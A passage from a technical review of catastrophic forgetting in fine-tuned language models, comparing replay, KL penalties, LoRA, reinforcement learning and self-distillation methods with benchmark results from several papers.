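The CoLaR model kept about 58% of its lead over guessing on ARC-Challenge and 70% on HellaSwag. It could hardly have done so if its general knowledge were "gone, not merely degraded", as Xie and colleagues say. Some of its collapse on MMLU may come from a lost ability to pick an answer letter.

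Their explanation for the difference between the methods fits the two-weight example. They argue that compressing every step changes how the model's internal state connects to its vocabulary, even for inputs unrelated to mathematics. Selective compression leaves many steps in ordinary words, so training keeps using that connection. This is plausible but untested, because the models also differ in other ways. The CoLaR model was another group's published release, and the selective one had a final stage of reinforcement learning.

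*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (Reynolds, 2025) reports an even larger fall, on a test other than MMLU. Flan-T5-Base, a model with 250 million parameters, was trained on 392,702 algebra problems such as "Solve 24=1601c-1605c for c". Its accuracy on such problems rose from 3.1% to 12.0%, while its accuracy on language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) fell from 81.0% to 16.5%. According to the abstract, the whole fall happened within the first 1,000 training steps, but the training curves show the score below 40% by that point and reaching 16.5% later, in a run of about 4,600 steps.

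Random guessing among the three labels would get about a third right, twice the model's final score, so a lost ability to compare sentences can't fully explain the result. The model may often have written something other than a label, perhaps a number, as it had learned to do for every algebra problem. The new training would still have caused that failure, but the failure would be narrower than the score suggests. Reynolds ran each experiment only once, but the choice of test questions can't explain a fall as large as 64.5 points.

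### When a model has no room left

The loss in these experiments covered only the new task, so they cannot show whether the model lacked room for its old skills or lost them because training did nothing to preserve them. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separates these two possibilities by varying how much spare capacity a model has. Earlier work cited in the paper estimates that modern language models can hold 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, which would limit a model with 6 million parameters to at most 24 million bits, or 3 megabytes.

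Marek and colleagues first trained models of this size on various mixtures of English and Spanish until they stopped improving. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages. Models with more Spanish in their training data predicted Spanish better and English worse. The models were too small to learn both languages well, and the order of training could not have caused the trade-off because they saw both languages throughout.

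They then fine-tuned two pretrained models of this size on Spanish and measured the damage to their English. One had been pretrained on 20 tokens of text per parameter (about 120 million tokens), which is near the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed computing budget. The other had been pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter (about 100 billion). During fine-tuning, the researchers penalised both models for changing their predictions on the kind of text used in pretraining, and varied the strength of the penalty.

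The lightly trained model learned Spanish without losing any English, but the heavily trained one could not. Under a weak penalty, it learned Spanish but lost much of its English. Under a strong penalty, it kept its English but made less progress in Spanish. In a related experiment, some small or heavily trained models under a strong penalty failed to reach a set level of Spanish even after 100 passes through the data.

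Long pretraining has this effect because any improvement in predicting the original text lowers the loss, so the model keeps using more of its capacity for finer details of that text. Eventually, almost any change to the weights damages something the model has learned. It is then like the two-weight model with two old tasks, which can't learn the new answer without losing part of the old ones.

If this is right, larger models should forget less, which seems to contradict Luo and colleagues. But the larger models in that study began with higher scores, so they had more to lose. Marek and colleagues trained models of different sizes until they all predicted the original text equally well, and under that condition the larger ones did forget less.

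It is hard to say how close the models people fine-tune are to their capacity limit. Developers train small models far beyond the 20-token ratio because small models cost less to run. Marek and colleagues put the highest ratios at 60,000 tokens per parameter, citing the technical report on Qwen3. Qwen3-4B belongs to that family, yet it lost only 0.9 points on MMLU when Cao and colleagues taught it to use tools. One likely reason is that a few thousand tool-use records contain much less new information than a whole language, so even a nearly full model might learn them without losing much. The capacity experiments also used models of at most 46 million parameters, and measured capacity indirectly through model size and pretraining loss.

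### Putting old behaviour back into the loss

If forgetting comes from a loss that ignores the old tasks, putting them back should prevent it. This is the idea of replay, and the penalty in the Spanish experiment is one form of it. The training loss becomes

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. Marek and colleagues mostly use the forward KL divergence for $L_{\text{replay}}$, computed on old text with a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher.

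Most developers of specialised models do not have the original training data, but they can sample a substitute from the model itself, because its output resembles the text it learned from. Marek and colleagues tried this on a model with 2 million parameters that learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. The model kept all four tasks when its training on each new one included replay, meaning examples it had generated before that task began. Without replay, learning each new task made the model lose the earlier ones. This training is off-policy because the replayed examples are generated by a frozen earlier copy of the model.

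Their largest test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they trained on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They gave the model only the marker that begins a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data, including a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. Prompting it with thousands of questions would have covered only the topics that someone thought to ask about. Fine-tuning on Verilog alone lowered the model's average score on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and a common-sense test. Adding the KL penalty on the generated text almost eliminated this drop.

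When the researchers took the replay text from the training data of a different model, OLMo 3, the KL penalty worked just as well, but ordinary next-token training on the same text caused more forgetting than no replay at all. This is probably because next-token training teaches the model to imitate the new text, while the KL penalty only keeps the model's predictions on that text from changing.

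In the small models, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but required proportionally more steps to learn the new task. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high learning rate and finish quickly without the usual forgetting.

A simpler remedy is to mix examples of other tasks into the new data. When Reynolds trained Flan-T5 on equal amounts of algebra and language inference, it scored 12.0% on algebra, the same as before, and 86.2% on inference. With one inference example for every 15 algebra problems, the scores were 11.7% and 83.8%. The original model had scored 81.0% on inference, so both mixtures improved the skill that training on algebra alone had destroyed. The two skills can therefore coexist in one small model. However, these results aren't evidence that general ability survived, because the inference examples came from the training set of the same benchmark used to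 test inference.

Mixing in general data is a harder test and has worked less well. When Luo and colleagues trained LLaMA-7b on their five tasks alone, its score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.72% to 26.8%. When they added 10,000 general instructions, it fell to 30%, so the addition prevented about 40% of the loss.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Translation Skills without General Ability Loss via Rationale Distillation*, compared mixed-in general data with text from the model itself. They fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on human translations between English and four other languages. In their own method, the model first receives a sentence with its correct translation and continues by writing an explanation, for example of an idiom or a historical reference. The researchers append the explanation to the translation and train on both. For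 a source sentence $x$, a translation $y$ and an explanation $r$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x, y)$$

The first part teaches the translation. The second rewards the model for still producing text it would have written before, so it acts as a form of replay. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct follow.

| Training data | Translation from English (COMET score) | GSM8K | Replies preferred to an older model's | Safe replies to harmful requests |
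|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.92 | 87.72% | 88.46% | 99.81% |
| Translations only | 85.34 | 28.35% | 4.87% | 27.12% |
| Translations and public instruction data | 85.55 | 72.10% | 50.58% | 98.85% |
| Translations and the model's own explanations | 85.43 | 88.32% | 85.62% | 99.42% |

All three kinds of training improved translation by about the same amount, so the damage in the second row was not a necessary result of translating better. Public instruction data repaired some of it, and the model's own explanations repaired nearly all of it. Wu and colleagues did not include MMLU among these tests.

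In an experiment in the paper's 2024 version, also by Wu, Zhao and colleagues, training Mistral-7B on explanations from any of three sources prevented most of the drop in its GSM8K score caused by training on translations alone. The score was originally 41.62% and fell to 0.23% with translations alone. It was 41.70% with the model's own explanations, 39.42% with explanations from the much larger Llama-3-70B, and 35.03% with explanations from Llama-2-7B. These results partly support the obvious explanation that a model's own text protects it best, but the gap between its own and the 70B model's explanations is only about 1.2 unpaired standard errors on GSM8K's 1,319 questions. A model trained only on translations may learn to stop after a short answer, which would ruin its score on problems that need written working.

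The same version of the paper measured interference directly by comparing gradients. An alternative method trains the model on both the human translation of a sentence and the model's own translation. The gradients for these two goals pointed in partly opposite directions in 24 of the model's 32 layers, and the method barely improved translation. With explanations, the gradients agreed in 25 layers. Training on two different answers to the same input creates a conflict, which training on the new answer followed by familiar text mostly avoids.

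### Whether LoRA reduces forgetting

LoRA restricts how fine-tuning can change the weights, so many developers expect it to limit forgetting. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. They measured forgetting by the average score on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, where guessing gives about 33%.

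After instruction training on code, a model with all its weights trained (full fine-tuning) scored 41.4% on this average, while a LoRA model of rank 64 scored 50.9% but learned less about programming. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less, so its advantage in code did not come only from learning less. In mathematics, the advantage almost vanished. After 16 passes through the data, full fine-tuning scored 55.9% and LoRA scored 56.7%, and full fine-tuning learned slightly more for a given amount of forgetting.

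*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) supports the result for code. In its experiments, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, though LoRA could forget more at high learning rates.

Marek and colleagues found the opposite. They pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more, as measured by the model's loss on text like its pretraining data. They used the same low learning rate, 0.00001, for every method, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, usually between 0.00005 and 0.0005. A badly chosen rate could explain why LoRA learned so little, but it doesn't readily explain the extra forgetting. The studies also differ in model size,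 data and measure, and no experiment has yet shown which difference reversed the result.

They are easier to reconcile given that LoRA limits the form of the weight changes but still minimises the loss on the new task alone. In the two-weight example, the harmful training changed only $w_1$. A rule that allowed changes to $w_1$ and froze $w_2$ would have prevented none of the damage and would have ruled out the solution that works for both tasks. A restriction helps if it happens to block harmful changes, and whether it does may depend on the task.

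LoRA gave little protection against forgetting in the translation experiments. Wu and colleagues used rank-16 LoRA for all the results above, including the fall from 87.72% to 28.35% on GSM8K. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports a substantial loss of earlier ability under ordinary LoRA. Adding a penalty on changes to the weights that mattered most for the old tasks recovered roughly 4 percentage points. The penalty provides information about those tasks that LoRA alone lacks.

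### Telling avoidable loss from unavoidable loss

Some forgetting is unavoidable when no setting of the weights can meet both the old and the new requirements. The model may have too little capacity, as in the Spanish experiment, or the requirements may contradict each other, as when a model must both keep its old translation of a sentence and replace it with a better one. Otherwise, such weights exist, and the model forgets because nothing in the training loss leads it to them.

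Developers can test whether a loss was necessary by repeating the training with strong replay. If the model learns the new skill as well as before and keeps its old scores, the original loss was avoidable. If it fails to learn the new skill even with more training, the cause is more likely to be limited capacity or a contradiction. By this test, Flan-T5 did not have to lose language inference to learn algebra, and the 7-billion-parameter models did not have to lose mathematics to learn translation. The 40% recovery in LLaMA-7b is inconclusive, since 10,000 instructions may have been too few. The model that compressed its reasoning with CoLaR fell to 25.44% on MMLU, while the selective method scored 42.26%. This suggests that most of the loss was avoidable, but a proper test would add replay to CoLaR.

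Overwriting therefore describes well what happens by default when the loss covers only the new task. The evidence that it must happen is firm only for very small models trained close to their limit. For models with a billion parameters or more, the successful rescues of old skills in Verilog and translation suggest that the more common cause is the lack of a training signal to retain those skills, although neither experiment reports a separate MMLU score.

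## The view that training on the model's own outputs protects old skills

Several research groups argue that on-policy training, in which a model learns a new skill from its own answers, can alone preserve the model's old skills, without replay. The first evidence came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model only on its own answers, and researchers then built distillation methods on the same principle.

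### Reinforcement learning and SFT at equal accuracy

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, taught Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems, answer undergraduate chemistry questions and call software tools. For each task, they trained some models with SFT and others with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. In mathematics and chemistry, SFT was distillation from a stronger model, because the training answers came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o respectively. They sampled up to 16 answers to each question and kept one that reached the right result.

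For reinforcement learning, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and a program marks each one 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. The method then subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark. If 16 of 64 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so training makes the right answers more likely with a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones less likely with a weight of 0.25. Many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, but they left that penalty out.

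The researchers measured retention on six tests: MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, IFEval, HumanEval and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A lightly trained model forgets less simply because it learns less, so they trained dozens of models with different settings instead of comparing one SFT model with one reinforcement-trained model. They plotted each model's new-task accuracy against its retention, then drew a curve for each method through the best combinations of the two.

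At equal accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement-trained models retained more of their old skills than the SFT models. Their scores on the old tests hardly changed as they improved on the new task, while the SFT models' scores fell with each gain. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp fall on the old tests. Larger models had the same trade-off, which appeared after SFT on chemistry at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The paper doesn't report MMLU separately, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from knowledge rather than instruction following or code.

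A change in answer format could have caused some of these losses. To check for deeper changes, the researchers fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to the original and trained models and compared which paragraphs each model represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means that every paragraph has the same neighbours in both models, the reinforcement-trained model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar new-task accuracy scored 0.56. SFT had therefore changed how the model processed text unrelated to chemistry or tools, although this doesn't necessarily mean the model had lost knowledge.

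### Why filtering a model's own answers keeps it close to its starting point

Many questions have more than one good answer. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question correctly in its own style 45% of the time, correctly in GPT-4o's style 5% of the time, and wrongly 50% of the time. If the model is trained only on its own correct answers, about nine in ten of them will still be in its own style. SFT on GPT-4o's answers instead pushes the model towards a style it rarely used.

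The table shows two invented outcomes, each with 90% accuracy. The last two rows give the KL divergence between the original and trained models in both directions.

| Answer | Original model | After filtering its own answers | After imitating GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, own style | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Right, GPT-4o's style | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **KL(original ‖ trained)** | | 0.51 | 1.39 |
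| **KL(trained ‖ original)** | | 0.37 | 1.95 |

Both models solve the task equally well, but the imitator has moved much further from its starting point. The extra movement comes entirely from a change of style that did not improve accuracy.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove a general version of this. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers, $S$ the set of right answers and $p(S)$ their total probability. For any distribution $q$ that gives only right answers,

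$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$. The first term is zero only if $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid S)$, the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. So among all perfectly accurate distributions, filtering gives the one closest to the model. In the example, its distance is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$, whereas the distance for a model that always answered correctly in GPT-4o's style would be $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$.

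Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong marks repeats this filtering as the model changes. The researchers prove that, under idealised conditions, this process ends at the accurate model closest to the original. They named the principle "RL's Razor" after Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Neural networks do not generally meet the conditions of the proof, so it explains a tendency but does not guarantee the result for a particular model. The proof also shows only that the model stays close to the original on the new task, so a separate argument is needed to connect that closeness to old skills.

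### Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

That connection is the paper's second claim, which its authors call an empirical forgetting law. If $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ the trained one and $\tau$ the set of new-task prompts, the law says that forgetting depends on

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

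A developer could compute this during training without any old data or general test.

The researchers tested the law most thoroughly on a toy task with a small image network. They trained it on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothes, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. In the digit task, any even digit was a correct answer for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. One SFT version always used the label 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones, while reinforcement learning accepted any correct answer.

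Across about 500 runs per method, a single curve relating KL divergence to forgetting fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning, and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). KL in the opposite direction fitted nearly as well (0.93). The fit was much weaker for the size of the weight changes (0.34 to 0.58, depending on the measure) and for changes in the network's internal activations (about 0.5). In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71% of the variation. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal attribute this weaker fit to noise in estimating both KL and forgetting.

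They also deliberately changed the distance in the toy task. For each picture, they calculated the perfectly accurate labelling closest to the original network's predictions and used it for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. The difference in forgetting therefore came from the choice of labels, not from a built-in tendency of SFT to forget more.

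The most important experiment for distillation used SFT to train a fresh model on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained model. The fresh model matched the reinforcement-trained model's combination of accuracy and retention. It learned from fixed text, without generating its own answers or being graded, so the data mattered more than the algorithm. The paper reports this result alongside the toy task, but Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found something similar in language models. They used SFT on answers saved from a model's reinforcement learning, and the SFT model gained slightly less and forgot slightly more than the reinforcement-trained one. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* reports that SFT on imitations of such answers also preserved earlier knowledge better in models that handle both images and text.

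So a developer could pay for reinforcement learning once, then distil the result into other copies of the original model at lower cost. These experiments don't cover a teacher from a different model family. Such a teacher's text may be just as accurate but very different from what the student would write, like the GPT-4o style in the example.

The law has held up less well outside the original experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting over two small models, three tasks and three training methods, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. The relationship also differed between tasks. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B trained on its own answers to MMLU questions, its KL divergence was only 3.0, but it lost 14.0 points on other tests. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, its KL divergence was 34.9 and it lost 0.9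 points. Within each task, reinforcement learning always had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss, but of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence did not always cause more forgetting. Padmanabhan and colleagues also got mixed results when they tested the law. The law works best for comparing runs on one task, and no fixed KL value marks a safe limit.

### How recent the model's own answers have to be

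Chen and colleagues used four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on instruction following (IFEval), on MMLU, or on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They split MMLU's questions into 12,000 for training and 2,042 for testing. They measured forgetting on the two tasks left out of training, on MATH, and on two safety tests. For SFT, they used only correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

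The table gives changes in percentage points for the two larger models. "Loss elsewhere" is the average fall on the other tests, so a negative number means an improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
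| Qwen-2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In four of the six rows, GRPO either learned more than SFT and still forgot almost nothing, or came within a point of SFT's gain. On IFEval, SFT learned more, which may explain part of its greater forgetting there. The MMLU rows also show that the test can miss losses in other abilities, since SFT raised Llama's MMLU score by 11.1 points while its other abilities fell by an average of 38.5. Some of that fall was in safety behaviour, so not all of it is necessarily lost knowledge.

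GRPO differs from SFT in several ways, and both research groups removed these differences one at a time. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the original model, and in most cases the results hardly changed. They also tried REINFORCE, an older method that does not compare answers within a group. Models trained with it learned less than those trained with GRPO, but mostly forgot little. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested whether training against wrong answers helps. On the chemistry task, a method that trained only on the model's own right answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT. The protection therefore seems to depend on whether the model produced the answers itself.

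But a model's own answers don't protect it if they are out of date. Chen and colleagues had each original model write five answers to every question, kept the correct ones, and trained the model on this fixed set. After training on MMLU questions, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points elsewhere with its own old answers, 28.9 with the 70B model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. Qwen-2.5-1.5B lost 14.0, 11.9 and 0.5 points respectively. The reasoning in the chemistry example would have predicted smaller losses from the fixed set, because a model's own answers should keep it close to its starting point.

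The proof about filtering assumes that the model matches the filtered distribution exactly. SFT on a small fixed set instead keeps raising the probability of the few answers in the set, including accidental details of their wording. The KL figures fit this explanation, since Llama's distance from the original model was 39.3 after SFT on its own old answers and 4.1 after GRPO.

In a further experiment, Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. SFT on these answers reached about the same new-task accuracy as SFT on the 70B model's text, or higher, with little or no forgetting. Both kinds of SFT on the model's own answers use the same loss and answers from the same model, which suggests that the difference in their results comes from the age of the answers. Refreshing the answers once per pass is also practical, because it takes much less compute than generating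 them at every training step.

Chen and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. SFT corresponds to minimising forward KL and reinforcement learning to minimising reverse KL, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also explains. Forward KL favours covering the whole target, so one might expect it to forget less. A simulation with a model shaped like a single bell curve matched this expectation. When learning the new task, the model lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

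The result reversed when the model had two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one that could move to the new task. Reverse KL moved the second curve and left the first almost untouched, while forward KL drew probability away from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap. A large language model is more like the two-curve case because it can already do many different things. But the forward KL run that caused forgetting used a learning rate 15 times that of the reverse KL run. At the same low rate, forward KL did not reach the new target in the steps allowed. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the researchers placed the new task further from anything the model already did.

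### Self-distillation from worked examples

Reinforcement learning needs a way to mark answers, and for many skills developers have only worked examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for this case. The student and teacher start as the same model, and each training step goes as follows:

1. The student receives a question $x$ and writes an answer $y$.
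2. The teacher receives the same question together with a worked example $c$ that answers it, and an instruction to respond in its own way.
3. The teacher computes its probabilities for every next token along the student's answer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights $\phi$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$, by the rule $\phi \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\phi$, with $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.05.

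The loss has the same form as $L_{\text{OD}}$, the loss for on-policy distillation, with the example $c$ added to the teacher's input. The derivation uses reverse KL, but forward KL worked better in practice. The slow update in step 5 matters because a frozen teacher failed to keep up with the student's progress, and a teacher identical to the current student made training unstable.

The method depends on a teacher that is accurate but close to the original model. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems unaided and 100% with the worked example in its input. Given the example, this teacher model had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original, against 1.26 for a model trained on the examples with SFT. The teacher still wrote much as before, so it was not simply copying the example.

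The next table shows the results for three skills. The last column averages the same six tests as in *RL's Razor*.

| Training | New task | MMLU | IFEval | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 71.7% | 74.3% | 65.5% |
| Science, SFT | 66.2% | 64.6% | 35.3% | 53.4% |
| Science, SDFT | 70.2% | 70.7% | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Tool use, SFT | 63.2% | 70.2% | 49.8% | 56.0% |
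| Tool use, SDFT | 70.6% | 71.5% | 71.9% | 65.4% |
| Medicine, SFT | 35.5% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 60.2% |
| Medicine, SDFT | 40.2% | 71.5% | 72.3% | 65.4% |

SDFT learned more than SFT on every task and forgot less. After science training, MMLU fell by 1.0 point with SDFT and 7.1 with SFT. After training on each of the other two tasks, it fell by 0.2 points with SDFT, compared with 1.5 and 1.2 with SFT. The 1.0-point drop is nearly twice the unpaired standard error, so a small real loss is likely but not certain.

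SFT on tool use or medicine barely changed MMLU scores but lowered IFEval scores by 24.5 and 17.7 points, respectively. In the science run, IFEval accounts for more than half of the total fall across the six tests. Much of what SDFT protected was therefore the model's ability to follow instructions. The 7.1-point fall on MMLU may also overstate the loss of knowledge. The science examples begin with reasoning, while the evaluation software scores MMLU by letter probabilities by default, so part of the fall may be due to a change of format.

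The researchers also tried repairing an SFT model by distilling the original model back into it on general prompts. After science training, this raised MMLU from 64.6% to 68.7% and the average from 53.4% to 60.2%, still short of SDFT. They then trained one model on all three skills in turn. With SDFT, it kept each skill as it learned the next, while with SFT, its performance on a skill fell once training switched to another.

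SDFT needs about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time. It also works poorly if the model cannot make good use of an example in its input. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model learned less from SDFT than from SFT, while SDFT beat SFT by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 points at 14 billion. Student models sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from a teacher whose input included a text. SDFT protects old behaviour by keeping the model close to it, which also makes large changes of behaviour harder. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had difficulty using SDFT to make a model reason at length if it did not do so already.

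### An independent rerun

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, repeated the comparison on four models and added a method of their own, gold-conditioned distillation (GCD). GCD uses the same kind of teacher as SDFT, one whose input includes the worked example, but the student trains on the example's fixed text, as in SFT, rather than on its own output. For each model, all three methods used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. The table shows the results of training on tool use.

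| Model | MMLU before | MMLU change (pp): SFT | GCD | SDFT | Tool-use accuracy: SFT | GCD | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 65.45% | −1.06 | −0.74 | −0.35 | 60.8% | 66.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.22% | −2.43 | −1.17 | −0.60 | 62.9% | 71.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.27% | −0.53 | −0.24 | −0.08 | 66.0% | 67.0% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.55% | −1.57 | −1.33 | −0.69 | 62.9% | 65.0% | 63.9% |

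In every row, SFT lost the most on MMLU, GCD less and SDFT the least. The average drops were 1.4 points for SFT, 0.9 for GCD and 0.4 for SDFT. Training on the teacher's full probabilities instead of single correct tokens reduced the average drop by about half a point, even though the text was still off-policy. Letting the student write the text reduced it by about another half point. Most of the individual differences are close to the standard error, so the consistent order is better evidence than any one row.

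SDFT also learned less than SFT in three of the four models, which makes it easier to retain old skills. Llama's tool-use score even fell after SDFT, from 52.6% to 35.1%. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which answered 62 of 97 test questions correctly after SDFT and 61 after SFT. SDFT also kept 0.9 points more on MMLU for that model, but it lowered the IFEval score from 40.8% to 17.1%, while SFT lowered it only to 33.1%.

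The trade-off was sharper for news that appeared after the models' training. All three models tested lost less on MMLU with SDFT than with SFT, but none learned to answer more than about 10% of the news questions with SDFT, compared with 36% to 48% with SFT. A student model with no information about an event writes wrong answers, and the teacher's token probabilities at each step of a wrong answer give it little help. Zhu and colleagues tried several other learning rates for SDFT on this task, with little improvement. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had reported 89% accuracy for SDFT on questions about natural disasters in 2025, but their teacher's input included the article as well as the answer. The method's success with new facts may therefore depend on what the teacher is given. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between self-distillation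 and SFT on a single task, but its assumptions evidently do not hold in these cases.

### Self-distillation from feedback

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed a related method for tasks in which a program or a person comments on the model's attempts. In self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), the teacher is the student model with the feedback added to its input. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns the numbers up to *n*, and its code wrongly included *n*. With the comment "Don't include n" in its input, the model gave lower probability to the part of the code that caused the error. Training then moved the student's probabilities in the same direction, whereas GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same score.

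The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They tested how well it kept its earlier abilities on MMLU-Pro, IFEval and two parts of ArenaHard, a test in which another model judges replies to realistic requests. For an off-policy comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct answers that the original model wrote with feedback in its input.

| Training | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | Average of the four other tests |
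|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.9% | 62.5% | 43.5% |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 42.7% | 61.9% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 62.3% | 41.8% |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 62.9% | 42.4% |

SDPO learned the most, and its average fell the least. But the MMLU-Pro scores are too close to distinguish the methods. With about 12,000 questions, the unpaired standard error of a difference is 0.6 points, and no method's score changed by more than that. Off-policy SFT kept its MMLU-Pro score nearly as well as the on-policy methods did. All three methods scored lower on ArenaHard than the original model, with SFT losing most in creative writing, where its score fell from 13.7% to 8.9%.

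Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested SDPO over longer training and found serious forgetting. After training on any single skill, their model scored between 83.8% and 87.8% on MMLU-R, a variant of MMLU, compared with 86.0% before training. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, every SDPO model lost between 1.3 and 7.1 points, while GRPO models lost at most 0.7. They then trained one model on mathematics, science, tool use and code in turn. With a frozen teacher, SDPO raised the competition mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, but it had fallen back to 34.4% by the end of the sequence. Tool use ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% originally, and general knowledge also fell below its starting level. With a teacher that moved 5% of the way to the student at every step, the model collapsed almost completely during training on the third skill. GRPO finished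 above the original model in every category.

SDPO and GRPO both train on the model's own fresh answers, so on-policy text cannot be enough to prevent forgetting. Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue that the difference comes from how much instruction the model gets per answer. SDPO corrects every token, including formatting and phrasing that don't affect whether the answer is right. If the teacher then copies the student, the model reinforces its own quirks. They also found that SDPO changed the model's weights and responses more than GRPO did, which fits the idea that forgetting grows with distance from the original model. If so, on-policy training helps only as far as it keeps the model close to the original, and a strong enough training signal can override that protection.

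### Other differences between the methods

Most of the headline comparisons change several things at once. GRPO differs from SFT on GPT-4o's answers in which model wrote the text, the text's style and age, the loss, and how many times the model trains on each answer. SDFT differs from SFT in using the student's own text instead of the example, and full probabilities instead of single tokens. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that SDFT did better than training on a fixed set of the same teacher's answers, but they compared accuracy on the new task, not retention. The most informative experiments change fewer things. *Retaining by Doing* compares fresh answers with old ones, and the rerun by Zhu and colleagues compares the three methods with shared settings. Both support some benefit from on-policy text. In the rerun, that benefit was about half a point on MMLU.

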